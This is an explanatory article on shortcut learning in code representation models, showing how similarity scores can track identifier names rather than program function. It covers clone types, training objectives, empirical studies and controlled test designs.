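# Shortcut learning in code representations: similarity scores that follow names instead of function

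## Code similarity, functional equivalence and shortcuts

A code representation model turns source code into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that software can compare programs by arithmetic. Programmers use these comparisons to find duplicated code, search a repository with a question in plain English, and supply a coding assistant with relevant examples. The model gives each pair of items a similarity score, and people often read a high score as a sign that two programs do the same job. The score can instead follow the names of variables and functions, known as identifiers, a kind of fault researchers call a shortcut. Identifiers usually describe what a program does, but a program behaves the same whatever names its variables have. A model that has learned to match names will therefore do well when the names are accurate and badly when they are not.

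Take three short Python functions, A, B and C.

```python
# A
def add_evens(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

```python
# B
def f(xs):
    return sum(x for x in xs if not x & 1)
```

```python
# C
def add_evens(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            total += n
    return total
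```

A adds up the even numbers in a list. B does the same in another style and shares no identifiers with A. C differs from A by one character, a 1 in place of a 0, so it adds up the odd numbers even though its name refers to even numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3], A and B return 2 and C returns 4.

A similarity score meant to measure function should put B nearer to A than C is, while one that measures text should put C much nearer.

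### Doing the same thing

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output and have the same effects for every permitted input. *EquiBench* (2025), a set of 2,400 program pairs for testing language models, uses nearly the same definition. Equivalence therefore depends on which inputs are permitted. A and B are equivalent on lists of whole numbers, but on [2.0, 4], A returns 6.0 while B stops with an error, because Python's `&` operator does not accept floating-point numbers.

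A two-line proof shows that A and B are equivalent. A whole number leaves no remainder when divided by 2 exactly when its last binary digit is 0, so both functions select the same numbers, and both add up what they select. But by Rice's theorem, a result from 1951, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Being equivalent to A is such a property, so equivalence is undecidable in general, as the appendix to *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. For example, suppose a function first runs a program P that has no outside effects, discards the result, and then does what A does. This function is equivalent to A exactly when P eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

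Particular pairs of programs can still be proved equivalent. The benchmark in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) has 100 equivalent pairs for each programming language it covers, and it requires a language model to supply a proof, which software then checks step by step. It requires a proof because a model can correctly judge two programs equivalent either by analysing their behaviour or by noticing a superficial similarity, and the judgement alone does not show which.

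Most studies use evidence weaker than proof. One option is an execution oracle, a test suite that researchers run on programs to decide whether they behave correctly or alike. For the code-search benchmark *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) attached up to ten tests to each of 939 Python tasks and ran the candidate programs against them, with a limit of five seconds per suite. Tests cover finitely many inputs, and *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out that passing them shows agreement on those inputs only. For example, A and C both return 4 on the list [1, 3, 4], so a suite with only that test would accept C as a correct version of A.

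The other option is to ask people, who usually judge whether two programs are functionally similar, a looser standard that requires the same main task but allows details to differ. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) applied this definition to 406 pairs of Java methods. It accepted a pair in which both methods computed an MD5 digest (a fingerprint of some data), although they handled text encoding, logging and errors differently. It rejected a pair in which both methods created ZIP files, because one archived a directory and the other built a particular application package. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul judged every pair independently before comparing notes, and disagreed on 42 of them, about one in ten. More than half of these disagreements were among the 37 pairs about secure hashing. One of the two also classified three methods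 differently when they appeared a second time. Human labels are therefore usable, but some are contestable even when specialists work from a written definition.

### Clones and their types

Software engineers were classifying similar code long before anyone trained neural networks on it. They call similar pieces of code clones, but they have never quite agreed on what the term covers. In *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, Roy and Cordy (2007) found no sound definition in the literature and criticized the usual ones for relying on vague words such as "similar". The usual definition has since become one that Ira Baxter, a clone-detection researcher, offered as a joke at a workshop, that clones are pieces of code that are similar according to some definition of similarity.

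The standard grading has four types.

| Type | What may differ | Example, starting from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments only | A with a comment added |
| 2 | Also identifiers, types and literal values | A with `total` renamed to `t` |
| 3 | Also some statements, which may be new, changed or missing | A with a line that skips negative numbers |
| 4 | The syntax as a whole, while the function stays the same | B |

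Types 1 to 3 are degrees of textual similarity, regardless of what the code does. C differs from A only in a literal value, so it counts as a Type 2 clone of A, a closer grade than B gets, even though it computes something else. Claims that a model recognises function concern Type 4 clones, also called semantic clones.

Definitions of Type 3 and Type 4 clones vary. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul compare two sources. In 1993, Carter and colleagues defined a Type 3 clone as similar code with small changes that adapt it to a new function, which describes C fairly well. In 2009, Roy and colleagues required only a copied fragment with further modifications. For Type 4, Carter and colleagues required identical function and allowed similar syntax, whereas Roy and colleagues required different syntax. The usual definition of Type 3 also doesn't limit how many statements may change, so there is no fixed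 boundary between Type 3 and Type 4. Two papers that report results on "Type 4 clones" may therefore be measuring different things.

### Like behaviour without like text

In *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste* (2010), Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel tested how much programs can differ in text and still behave alike. They asked about 400 computer science undergraduates, who could work in small teams, to write the same Java function to split a string of email addresses and sort the valid from the invalid. Tutors supervised the work to prevent copying. Of 156 submissions, 109 compiled and passed a common test suite. The shortest had 8 statements and the longest 55.

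The researchers then ran two clone detectors, ConQAT, which compares sequences of tokens (the words and symbols of the code), and DECKARD, which compares syntax trees. They set both far more loosely than anyone would in practice. An ideal detector would have matched every pair. The better of the two, DECKARD, matched 0.8% of pairs as whole programs and found some shared fragment in 9.7%; ConQAT managed 0.1% and 3.2%. (DECKARD could process only 50 of the programs, for reasons of Java version.)

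Better tools of the same kind would not have helped much. The researchers inspected 55 pairs by hand, and in all but 4 the programs used different algorithms or data structures. Some students split the string with a library call, some with a different library class, and some with their own loops. They all worked from one specification, with a fixed function signature and the same tests, so programs written without these constraints would probably vary more. The main reservation is that "same behaviour" here means passing the same tests. A later study, *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different*, repeated the exercise on 2,800 contest programs in Java and C. It found no two files that were syntactically similar as a whole, and partial similarity in under 16% of pairs.

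Textual similarity is therefore a poor test of functional equivalence. It misses most independently written programs that do the same thing, and it wrongly accepts C as equivalent.

### From vectors to verdicts and rankings

Learned models are supposed to do better by comparing programs in a space where distance reflects meaning. An embedding is the fixed-length vector that a model assigns to a piece of text or code. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the usual steps. The model splits the input into tokens, computes a vector for each that takes the surrounding tokens into account, and combines these into one vector, often by averaging. When the input is code, the model processes names such as `add_evens` and `total` along with `if` and `%`, and nothing in the procedure indicates that the names can be changed without changing what the program does.

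The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and it ignores their lengths. All but one of the 23 embedding set-ups that Kapoor and Khan tested used it.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose a model gives A the vector (4, 3), B the vector (3, 4) and C the vector (4, 2). A and B then score 0.96, while A and C score 0.98. A clone detector accepts every pair that scores above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.95 accepts both pairs, and raising it to 0.97 leaves only A and C. No threshold accepts B and rejects C, because the two scores are in the wrong order. Code search sorts all candidates by their score against the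 query and shows the top few, so a search for code like A would list C before B.

Four measures are common for verdicts:

- Precision is the share of a detector's "clone" verdicts that are right.
- Recall is the share of true clone pairs that the detector finds.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either of them is low.
- AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, is the chance that a random clone pair scores higher than a random non-clone pair.

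AUC needs no threshold, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 depends on a threshold and can be high even for a useless detector. If 97 of every 100 pairs in a dataset are clones, a detector that labels every pair a clone gets an F1 of about 0.98. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between predictions and labels and is 0 for such a detector.

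A threshold that works well on one dataset can fail on another. With one embedding model and a set of contest programs, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul got a coefficient of 0.94 at a threshold of about 0.5. At 0.19, the best threshold for BigCloneBench (a widely used Java dataset with its own problems), the same scores gave 0.31. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with programs rewritten without changing their behaviour. Sometimes a detector's scores no longer separated clones from non-clones. In other cases the scores kept their order but shifted across the fixed threshold, which a new threshold can partly fix. A drop in F1 after renaming is therefore hard to interpret unless AUC is also reported.

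Search calls for measures of order:

- Recall@k, also called Hit@k, is the share of queries whose right answer appears among the first k results.
- MRR, mean reciprocal rank, is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first right answer.
- NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, credits each relevant result by an amount that shrinks with the logarithm of its rank, and divides the total by that of a perfect ordering.

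If a search for A puts C first and B, the only right answer, second, then Recall@1 is 0, Recall@5 is 1, the reciprocal rank is 0.5 and NDCG is 1/log₂3, or about 0.63. Papers define Recall@k slightly differently. *ArkTS-CodeSearch* (2026) defines it as above, while *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) defines it as the share of all relevant items that reach the top k. *Struc-EMB* (2025) also uses Recall@k for that share, and uses Hit@k for whether at least one relevant item appears in the top k. Recall@k and Hit@k are equal under these definitions when each query has exactly one right answer.

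### Shortcuts, and why names make a good one

All these measures count right answers, but a model can get right answers for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved to other corners it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. Both rules fit the training data equally well, and no test with the same arrangement could have distinguished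 them. Larger systems fail in the same way. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly connects reliance on names in code to shortcut learning. In ordinary code, names are statistically informative, so a model trained on it gains by using them. But renaming a local variable consistently throughout a function is a semantics-preserving transformation: it leaves the function's control flow, data flow and results unchanged. (There are exceptions, such as programs that look up their own variables by name at run time, which Shen and colleagues exclude.) A rule that depends on names can therefore score well on ordinary test data but fail after a renaming that doesn't change the code's behaviour, which is what Geirhos and colleagues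 mean by a shortcut.

The analogy is limited because a programmer chooses the name `add_evens` to tell the reader what the function does, while the grass under a cow is incidental. Good names help people find defects faster, and misleading ones cause experienced programmers to misread code at first. When a snippet calls a function defined elsewhere, the name may be the only evidence of what that function does. Shen and colleagues therefore do not want models to ignore names, but they ask what happens when a name and the code under it disagree, as in C. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same kind of test for images, using a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Names and function mostly agree in ordinary code, so separating their effects requires pairs that vary the two independently.

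Names are also tempting because they can succeed where structure fails. Juergens and colleagues print two of the student programs in full. The programs split the input with different routines and arrange their checks differently, but one collects its results in `valid` and the other in `validAddresses`, and both put the rejects in `invalidAddresses`. A model that matched vocabulary would probably pair them correctly. In earlier work that Juergens and colleagues review, Marcus and Maletic grouped pieces of code by shared vocabulary, including comments, and found several separate implementations of lists. The method had trouble where comments were missing or misleading.

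## How training ties similarity to names

Shared vocabulary helped Marcus and Maletic because programmers tend to use the same words for the same jobs. The naturalness hypothesis, a broader version of this observation, is that the code people write is repetitive and predictable, like ordinary language, so statistical models of language should also work on code. Kang, Bissyandé and Lo, in *Assessing the Generalizability of code2vec Token Embeddings*, credit the hypothesis with encouraging researchers to apply language-processing techniques to programs.

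Names make code much easier to predict, so it is sensible for a model to use them. Suppose that 99 of every 100 functions called `add_evens` do add even numbers. A model that reads only the name is right 99 times, and reading the rest of the code can correct it at most once. Training on such code therefore does very little to make the model use the test `n % 2 == 0`. The model goes wrong when it relies on a name that the code contradicts, as it would if it trusted the name of C. Shen and colleagues call this lexical overemphasis, meaning disproportionate sensitivity to names when the relevant structure of the program is unchanged.

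### Predicting a method's name

*code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict a Java method's name from its body, using 14 million methods from about 10,000 GitHub projects.

A parser first turns the body into a syntax tree, whose leaves hold the variable names, literal values and some keywords. The system then takes pairs of leaves along with the path through the tree that connects them. For the statement `x = 7`, it records `x`, the path up to the assignment and down again, and `7`. Each of these three parts has a learned vector, and the network merges them into one. A weighted average over all the pairs gives a single vector v for the whole method. Every candidate name y also has a vector t, and the network computes the probability of a name as

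$$q(y)=\frac{\exp(v\cdot t_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(v\cdot t_{y'})}$$

The loss is −log q of the name the programmer chose. It falls as v moves towards that name's vector and away from the others. Training therefore moves the vectors of two methods with the same name towards the same point, whatever the methods compute, so A and C would both move towards `add_evens`. Names inside the method body also help the model predict the method's name, since a body that mentions `numbers` and `total` is probably adding something up.

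Alon and colleagues measured how much each part of the input contributes by hiding parts of it from the trained model. The model's F1 on the words in method names was 58.4 with the full input, 40.6 with only the leaves, and 12.3 with only the paths. The leaves include keywords and literals, so the test somewhat overstates the share due to identifiers. The model had also never trained on inputs with parts missing. Structure contributed something, because the full score exceeds the sum of the other two. For instance, the model gave `reverseArray` a probability of 77% for a method whose body contains the names `array` and `newArray` but not the word "reverse".

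Still, they list dependence on variable names among the model's limitations. They trained it on popular projects, where naming is usually good, and its predictions were usually less accurate when names were uninformative or misleading.

### Filling in missing tokens

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, used a different objective, which needs no label at all. They joined each of 2.1 million functions to its documentation, hid 15% of the tokens at random, and trained a 125-million-parameter model to restore them. If M is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

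$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x^{\text{masked}})$$

where x with the label "masked" is the text that remains visible. Names lower this loss in several ways. If the mask covers one of the three uses of `total` in A, the model can copy the word from another. If it covers `add_evens`, documentation such as "Add up the even numbers" nearly gives the answer away. Even the 0 in `n % 2 == 0`, the character that separates A from C, is easiest to predict from the function's name. And if the mask happens to cover every use of a variable, any consistent replacement would produce an equivalent program, but the loss still favours the word that the programmer picked.

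Feng and colleagues added a second task that also used 6.4 million functions without documentation. Simple language models replaced some tokens with plausible alternatives, and CodeBERT had to predict which tokens were original. A name that doesn't fit the surrounding code is a useful clue in this task too.

Neither pre-training task compares two programs, so the model learns about similarity only indirectly until it is fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular job. In the CodeBERT paper's code-search test, which mixed the right function with 999 others, fine-tuned CodeBERT reached an average MRR of 0.760. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pre-trained only on ordinary text, reached 0.697 after fine-tuning. A model pre-trained from scratch on code without documentation reached 0.663. Pre-training on English apparently helped more than pre-training on code alone, as one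 would expect if much of the task is connecting the words of a query to the words in names. The comparison is rough, though, because RoBERTa was pre-trained on far more text.

### Matching text to code

Contrastive learning shapes the similarity score directly by pulling the embeddings of matched pairs together and pushing others apart, so the choice of pairs determines what "similar" means to the model. According to *CodeCSE* (2024), the usual pairs are functions and their documentation, because these already exist in code repositories. Repositories don't contain ready-made pairs of functions that do the same thing, so the CodeRetriever system collects candidates by matching function names and documentation, then uses a trained classifier to remove bad ones. Names therefore partly determine which functions it is trained to treat as similar. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent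 Method Names* (2025) pairs method bodies with their names, and notes that such data is easy to obtain because most names fit their bodies.

The standard loss is InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) presents it as the problem of picking out one true match from N samples. *CLARC* (2026), a code-search benchmark for C and C++, writes it as follows for a batch of N queries q and pieces of code c:

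$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i,c_j)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the embeddings, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The code belonging to the other queries in the batch serves as the wrong answers.

A small invented example shows how well a model can do by matching words alone. The query is "add even numbers", the batch has three pieces of code, and τ is 0.25. Suppose the model only compares the words in the query with the words in identifiers, counting "evens" as "even". Code A's identifiers contain five different words (add, even, numbers, total and n), including all three from the query, so the cosine is 3/√(3 × 5), or about 0.77. Identifiers that share no words with the query score 0.

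| Code labelled as the match | Other code in the batch | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | `read_file`, `sort_users` | 0.09 |
| B | `read_file`, `sort_users` | 1.10 |
| C | `read_file`, `sort_users` | 0.09 |
| A | `read_file`, C | 0.72 |

Guessing at random among three candidates gives a loss of log 3, or 1.10. Matching words lowers the loss to 0.09 for A, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. B does what the query describes, but the model does no better on it than random guessing. C does the wrong thing and gets the same low loss as A. Only the last batch penalizes word matching. It contains both A and C, so a model that compares names cannot get below log 2, or 0.69, at any temperature. To do better, the model has to use the one character that differs between A and C.

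Batches like the last one are rare if the pairs are sampled at random. Bigger batches are more likely to include a close competitor, but most of the functions in them will still be unrelated. OpenAI used batches of between 4,976 and 12,288 pairs for the models in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022). Random mismatches are easy to detect. When Shen and colleagues asked models whether a description fitted a function with its original names, the models rejected every randomly chosen wrong description. Some developers now add hard negatives, which are examples chosen because they resemble the right answer. One training pipeline in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) adds them in its second stage.

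Contrastive training is still common. The survey lists Nomic Embed Code, with 7 billion parameters, among the models that use it, and *CORE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code retrieval, includes the much smaller CodeRankEmbed. The contrastive loss does not inherently favor names. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020) applies the same loss to variants of a single program, which is meant to make models rely less on superficial features.

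### Three earlier studies

These incentives make models likely to rely on names. *Which Features are Learned by CodeBert* (2023) measured how strongly they do so by replacing programmers' chosen names with meaningless ones and retraining the models on the altered code. With all names anonymised, the score for Java code search fell from 70.36% to 17.42%, and the score for clone detection fell from 94.87% to 86.77%.

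The models were trained on anonymised code, so unfamiliar names cannot explain the drop. They could learn from the rest of the code, but they learned little that helped with search. This partly reflects the task, because an English query has little in common with code except names. A person would also struggle to find the right function among anonymised ones. Clone detection compares code with code, so keywords, operators and structure can still be compared. The study also took its baseline scores from the paper on GraphCodeBERT, a successor to CodeBERT, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

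Kang and colleagues tested whether what code2vec learns by predicting method names is useful for other tasks. They added its token vectors, which mostly represent names, to existing systems for three tasks. For comparison, they used GloVe, a language-processing method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and trained it on code treated as plain text.

- **Writing comments.** The best system started from random vectors and scored 33.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text. With code2vec vectors the same set-up scored 29.3. The vectors did help in some weaker set-ups, in one case raising the score from 26.7 to 31.0.
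- **Identifying authors.** The data consisted of nine contest programs by each of 250 people. A network with code2vec vectors named the right author 39% of the time, against 50% with GloVe and 69% with random vectors. A simpler system based on weighted counts of words and phrases reached 77%.
- **Detecting clones.** They averaged the token vectors in each program and accepted pairs with a cosine above 0.8. On student solutions to 104 problems, this found 45% of the true pairs, but only 3% of the pairs it accepted were right. The original detector, SourcererCC, which counts shared tokens, was right 87% of the time but found only 1% of the pairs.

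The clone result is the most relevant to similarity. Averaged name vectors matched many programs with related vocabulary, but nearly all of these programs differed in function. The study did not establish why the vectors transferred so badly. It tested token vectors, not code2vec's vectors for whole methods, and Kang and colleagues accept that the way they used the token vectors may have been too naive.

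In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) examined attention in transformer models with between 110 million and 3.7 billion parameters, including CodeBERT. Attention weights set how much each token draws on every other token. The researchers ran 3,000 pieces of Python code through the models, treated two tokens as linked if the attention between them exceeded 0.05, and compared these links with the real relations in the code. These links covered about 30–40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations, which show how values pass from one variable to another.

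Attention linked identifiers to other identifiers, and syntactic tokens such as `if` and `==` to other syntactic tokens, but it largely missed relations between the two groups. When the comparison included those relations, the mismatch per token grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2. In the code `if ignore is None`, for example, `if` attended to `is` but not to `ignore`. Links like the missing one between `if` and `ignore` connect the name `n` in A to the condition that decides which numbers to add.

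Anand and colleagues concluded that the models cannot properly follow what a program does, and suggested that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers. This goes well beyond the evidence, because a model may pass information between two tokens through a third, or through several layers, without a strong direct link. The larger models also had fewer of the expected links, even though they did better on coding benchmarks. The researchers attributed this to shortcuts and memorised code, but it could equally mean that the measure doesn't capture how larger models carry the information. The results also depend heavily on the cut-off below which attention values are discarded. Earlier studies used 0.3, which discarded more than 99.5% of the values, and some reached much more favourable conclusions.

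### Newer tests of name dependence

Reliance on names has been retested the most clearly of these findings. In 2026, Shen and colleagues tested CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT again, along with larger models from 2024 such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Performance generally fell when names were misleading or less informative. *CLARC* reports that newer search models still depend on identifiers.

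In *CRUSTPairs*, Hejlek, Almeida and Lopes (2026) found a case where the dependence on names nearly disappears. They collected 1,857 pairs of contest programs, each pair solving the same problem in C and in Rust. Each model had to find the Rust partner of a C program among 187 candidates, first with the original names and then with every user-chosen name replaced.

| Method | MRR with original names | Share kept after renaming |
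|---|---|---|
| Weighted word matching (TF-IDF) | 0.206 | 76% |
| UniXcoder, no fine-tuning | 0.189 | 66% |
| UniXcoder, all parameters fine-tuned with InfoNCE | 0.792 | 97% |

UniXcoder, a pre-trained code model from 2022, lost a larger share of its score without names than plain word matching did. After contrastive training on 1,485 of the pairs, it lost almost nothing. On the quarter of the test pairs that differed most in structure, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 0.550 with names to 0.611 without them.

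The training data probably explains the change. Contest programmers favour short names, and `n` appears on both sides of 85 of the 187 test pairs, so matching names seldom identify the right partner. InfoNCE then rewards the use of other features that do. This supports the view that models learn to rely on names because names identify the correct match in their training pairs, not because of contrastive training as such. However, renaming left types, library calls and text strings intact, so the fine-tuned model may have used those cues rather than the programs' logic.

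The results of the other two studies need more caution and should not be used as estimates for a current embedding model. The attention figures come from models of at most 3.7 billion parameters, and the transfer results come from token vectors from a single 2018 design.

### Likeness between names

A model that relied on names would at least need to know which names mean the same thing. `len` and `size` can be interchangeable even though they share only one letter, while `minText` and `maxText` look alike but have opposite meanings. *IdBench* (Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel, 2019) surveyed 500 developers about pairs of identifiers from JavaScript code. Separate questions covered how related the two names were and whether one could replace the other, and the paper calls the second property similarity.

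| Pair | Relatedness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `substr`, `substring` | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| `count`, `total` | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| `setMinutes`, `setSeconds` | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| `rows`, `columns` | 0.88 | 0.08 |

They compared these ratings with the scores of five learned embeddings and two measures that only compare spelling. The best embedding had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the developers' ratings of relatedness, but only 0.38 with their ratings of similarity. Spelling alone reached 0.32 on similarity, so learning added little there. The developers' own agreement on similarity was only 0.62, where 1 is perfect, but an embedding could still score well above 0.38.

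Many of the errors came from treating opposites as similar. An embedding learns from the code around a name, and `rows` and `columns` appear in much the same surroundings. An embedding built from syntax paths placed `cols` closest to `rows`, and code2vec's vectors for method names placed `notEqual` among the nearest neighbours of `equal`. The syntax-path embedding also placed `total` closest to `count`, a correct match that comparing spellings would miss. FastText, the embedding with the best overall scores, builds its vectors from fragments of words. It handled variants of one word well but missed synonyms such as `item` and `entry`.

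Wainakh and colleagues tested embeddings that give each name one fixed vector. Models such as CodeBERT instead compute a new vector for each use of a name from the surrounding code, so the correlations don't directly apply to them. But these models also learn names from context, and names with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts.

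## Separating the effect of names from the effect of function

A model whose embeddings confuse `rows` with `columns` might still compare whole programs well. Ordinary pairs of programs are a poor test of this because they differ in many ways at once. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly called programs equivalent more often when they scored as more similar on some measures, but also when they were longer. Such correlations don't identify the cause of the errors. To find it, an experimenter has to change one property and hold the others fixed. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by the colours of its walls, although rats' colour vision is crude at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once experimenters controlled for smell.

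### Four kinds of pair

For code, the properties to separate are function and names. Two programs can have the same function or different functions, and they may or may not share names in either case. The table gives an example of each combination, using A, B and C from the opening section. The mean scores are invented.

| Function | Names | Program compared with A | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
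| Same | Same | B, rewritten with A's names | 0.95 |
| Same | Different | B | 0.70 |
| Different | Same | C | 0.90 |
| Different | Different | C, rewritten with names such as `f` and `xs` | 0.40 |

The function effect F is the average gain in score from sharing a function, with names held fixed. The name effect N is the average gain from sharing names, with function held fixed. Write s₁₁, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₀₀ for the four means in the order of the table, so that the first subscript is 1 if the function is the same and the second is 1 if the names are the same. Then

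$$F=\tfrac12\big[(s_{11}+s_{10})-(s_{01}+s_{00})\big]=\tfrac12\big[(0.95+0.70)-(0.90+0.40)\big]=0.175$$

$$N=\tfrac12\big[(s_{11}+s_{01})-(s_{10}+s_{00})\big]=\tfrac12\big[(0.95+0.90)-(0.70+0.40)\big]=0.375$$

For this imaginary model, sharing names raises the score more than twice as much as sharing a function.

Suppose a benchmark contains only pairs that share both function and names and pairs that share neither. Its clones average 0.95 and its non-clones 0.40. If individual scores stay near these means, a threshold of 0.7 separates them perfectly and the model looks excellent. But the gap of 0.55 is the sum of the two effects, since F + N always equals s₁₁ − s₀₀. A model that responded only to function could produce the same gap, and so could one that responded only to names. Telling these cases apart requires the missing pairs, because F − N equals s₁₀ − s₀₁. Here that difference is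 −0.20, so pairs that share only function score lower on average than pairs that share only names.

The four means are also worth reporting, because F and N are averages. In the example, the model responds to function mainly when the names differ. Sharing a function then adds 0.30 to the score, compared with only 0.05 when the names match.

Code search depends on the order of scores, so another useful measure is how often A scores higher with B than with C. *Neural Embeddings for Text* (2022) applies the same test to ordinary writing, with an anchor text, a text of similar meaning and a text from another group. Random scores would order half of these triplets correctly. But Kapoor and Khan supply four faulty versions for nearly every task, and with four, random scores would place at least one above the correct version 80% of the time.

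Counting correct orderings also avoids the problem that similarity scores can span very different ranges. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026), CodeBERT's cosine similarity for pairs of vulnerable and benign functions averaged 0.9988, with a standard deviation of 0.0036. A name effect of 0.01 would be large on that scale but negligible in the invented example. The paper says these high scores capture closeness in meaning, which would be true only if unrelated functions scored clearly lower. F and N therefore need to be compared with a reference, such as the spread of scores among unrelated programs.

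### Controls

Before testing a model, researchers can test the dataset with a baseline that uses only the names in each program. If it does nearly as well as the full models, high scores on that dataset are no evidence that a model uses anything else. The Linear-Model is such a baseline for BigCloneBench. If names and function vary independently in a dataset, a name-only baseline can do no better than chance. In code search, names can also leak through the query. *CLARC* instructed the language model that wrote its queries to describe each function's purpose and leave out its identifiers.

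The choice of replacement names matters too.

| Replacement | First line of A | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | `def func_a(var_a):` | Removes the meaning but still marks functions and variables |
| Random | `def qzv(kwm):` | Removes that information as well |
| Misleading | `def read_file(path):` | Adds a false meaning |

*CLARC* includes versions of code with neutral and random names, while Shen and colleagues compare numbered placeholders with misleading names taken from other programs. Neutral names show how much performance a model loses without the information in the original names. A further drop with misleading names suggests the model also relies on the false information in them.

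Placeholders can also introduce a less obvious problem by giving both programs in a pair the same names. *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection* (Inoue, 2026) replaced every method name with `METHOD`, the first parameter with `METHODPARAMETER0`, and so on. This removes the meaning of the names but makes them match across the two methods, so these pairs belong with those that share names in the four-way test.

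Edits also need to be of similar size, because large ones move an embedding further than small ones. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, had a language model rewrite short programs without changing their behaviour. They divided each program into blocks of roughly one statement, counted the blocks that changed, and divided by the number of blocks in the longer version. They then measured how far each rewrite moved the embedding, as 100 × (1 − cosine). These are the averages for Qwen3-8B, an embedding model with 8 billion parameters:

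| Share of blocks changed | Control flow | Names, layout and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 33–66% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Over 66% | 3.7 | 7.6 |

At every matched size of change, the model is more sensitive to names and layout than to structure. Comparing a heavy rewrite of control flow (3.7) with a light change of names and layout (2.8) would suggest the opposite. The right-hand column includes changes to layout and comments as well as names, so it does not measure the effect of names alone.

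Measuring the effect of function also requires controlling for the size of the edit. C differs from A by one character and B differs almost everywhere, so a low score for B partly reflects the size of the rewrite. A fairer comparison for C is A with `n % 2 <= 0` in place of `n % 2 == 0`. This also changes one character but still selects the even numbers, because in Python a whole number divided by 2 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. A model that responds to function should rate this version as more similar to A than C is.

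Very small edits are weak evidence of whether a model relies on names or function. In *CreativeBench* (2026), renaming one variable moved an embedding by a cosine distance of 0.0008, while solutions to the same task by different language models were 0.0813 apart on average. *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection* (2024) reports that small mutations had little effect on clone detectors' results, and concludes that the models had learned the code's inherent meaning. That may be true, but the results of a model that relied on names could also change little if the mutations left most of the names alone.

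If the model is trained for the task, the training and test data should be split by functionality. Solutions to the same problem tend to share vocabulary, so a model trained on some of them can recognise the rest by their words. Sun and colleagues therefore kept all the solutions to a given problem in the same split when they trained classifiers to identify algorithms.

Finally, the labels "same function" and "different function" need to be checked. Running two programs can prove with a single input that they differ, but it can rarely prove them equivalent. Deliberate faults need checking too. In early versions of Kapoor and Khan's benchmark, 127 of 400 functions that a language model had written to be wrong passed their tests. For rewrites meant to preserve behaviour, Sun and colleagues required 100 passed tests and approval by a second language model, and they inspected a fifth of the accepted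 rewrites by hand. Pure renaming is easier to verify. Shen and colleagues check that the syntax trees before and after are identical except for the names.

### Information that the score ignores

An embedding can contain information about function that hardly affects the similarity score. Suppose a model represents each program with three numbers. The first two are (3, 0) for A's names and (0, 3) for B's, and the third is 1 for adding even numbers and −1 for adding odd ones. A is then (3, 0, 1), B is (0, 3, 1) and C is (3, 0, −1). A classifier that reads the third number identifies the function every time. But the cosine is only 0.1 for A and B, which share a function, and 0.8 for A and C, which share names. The four-way test gives a function effect of 0.2 and a name effect of 0.9.

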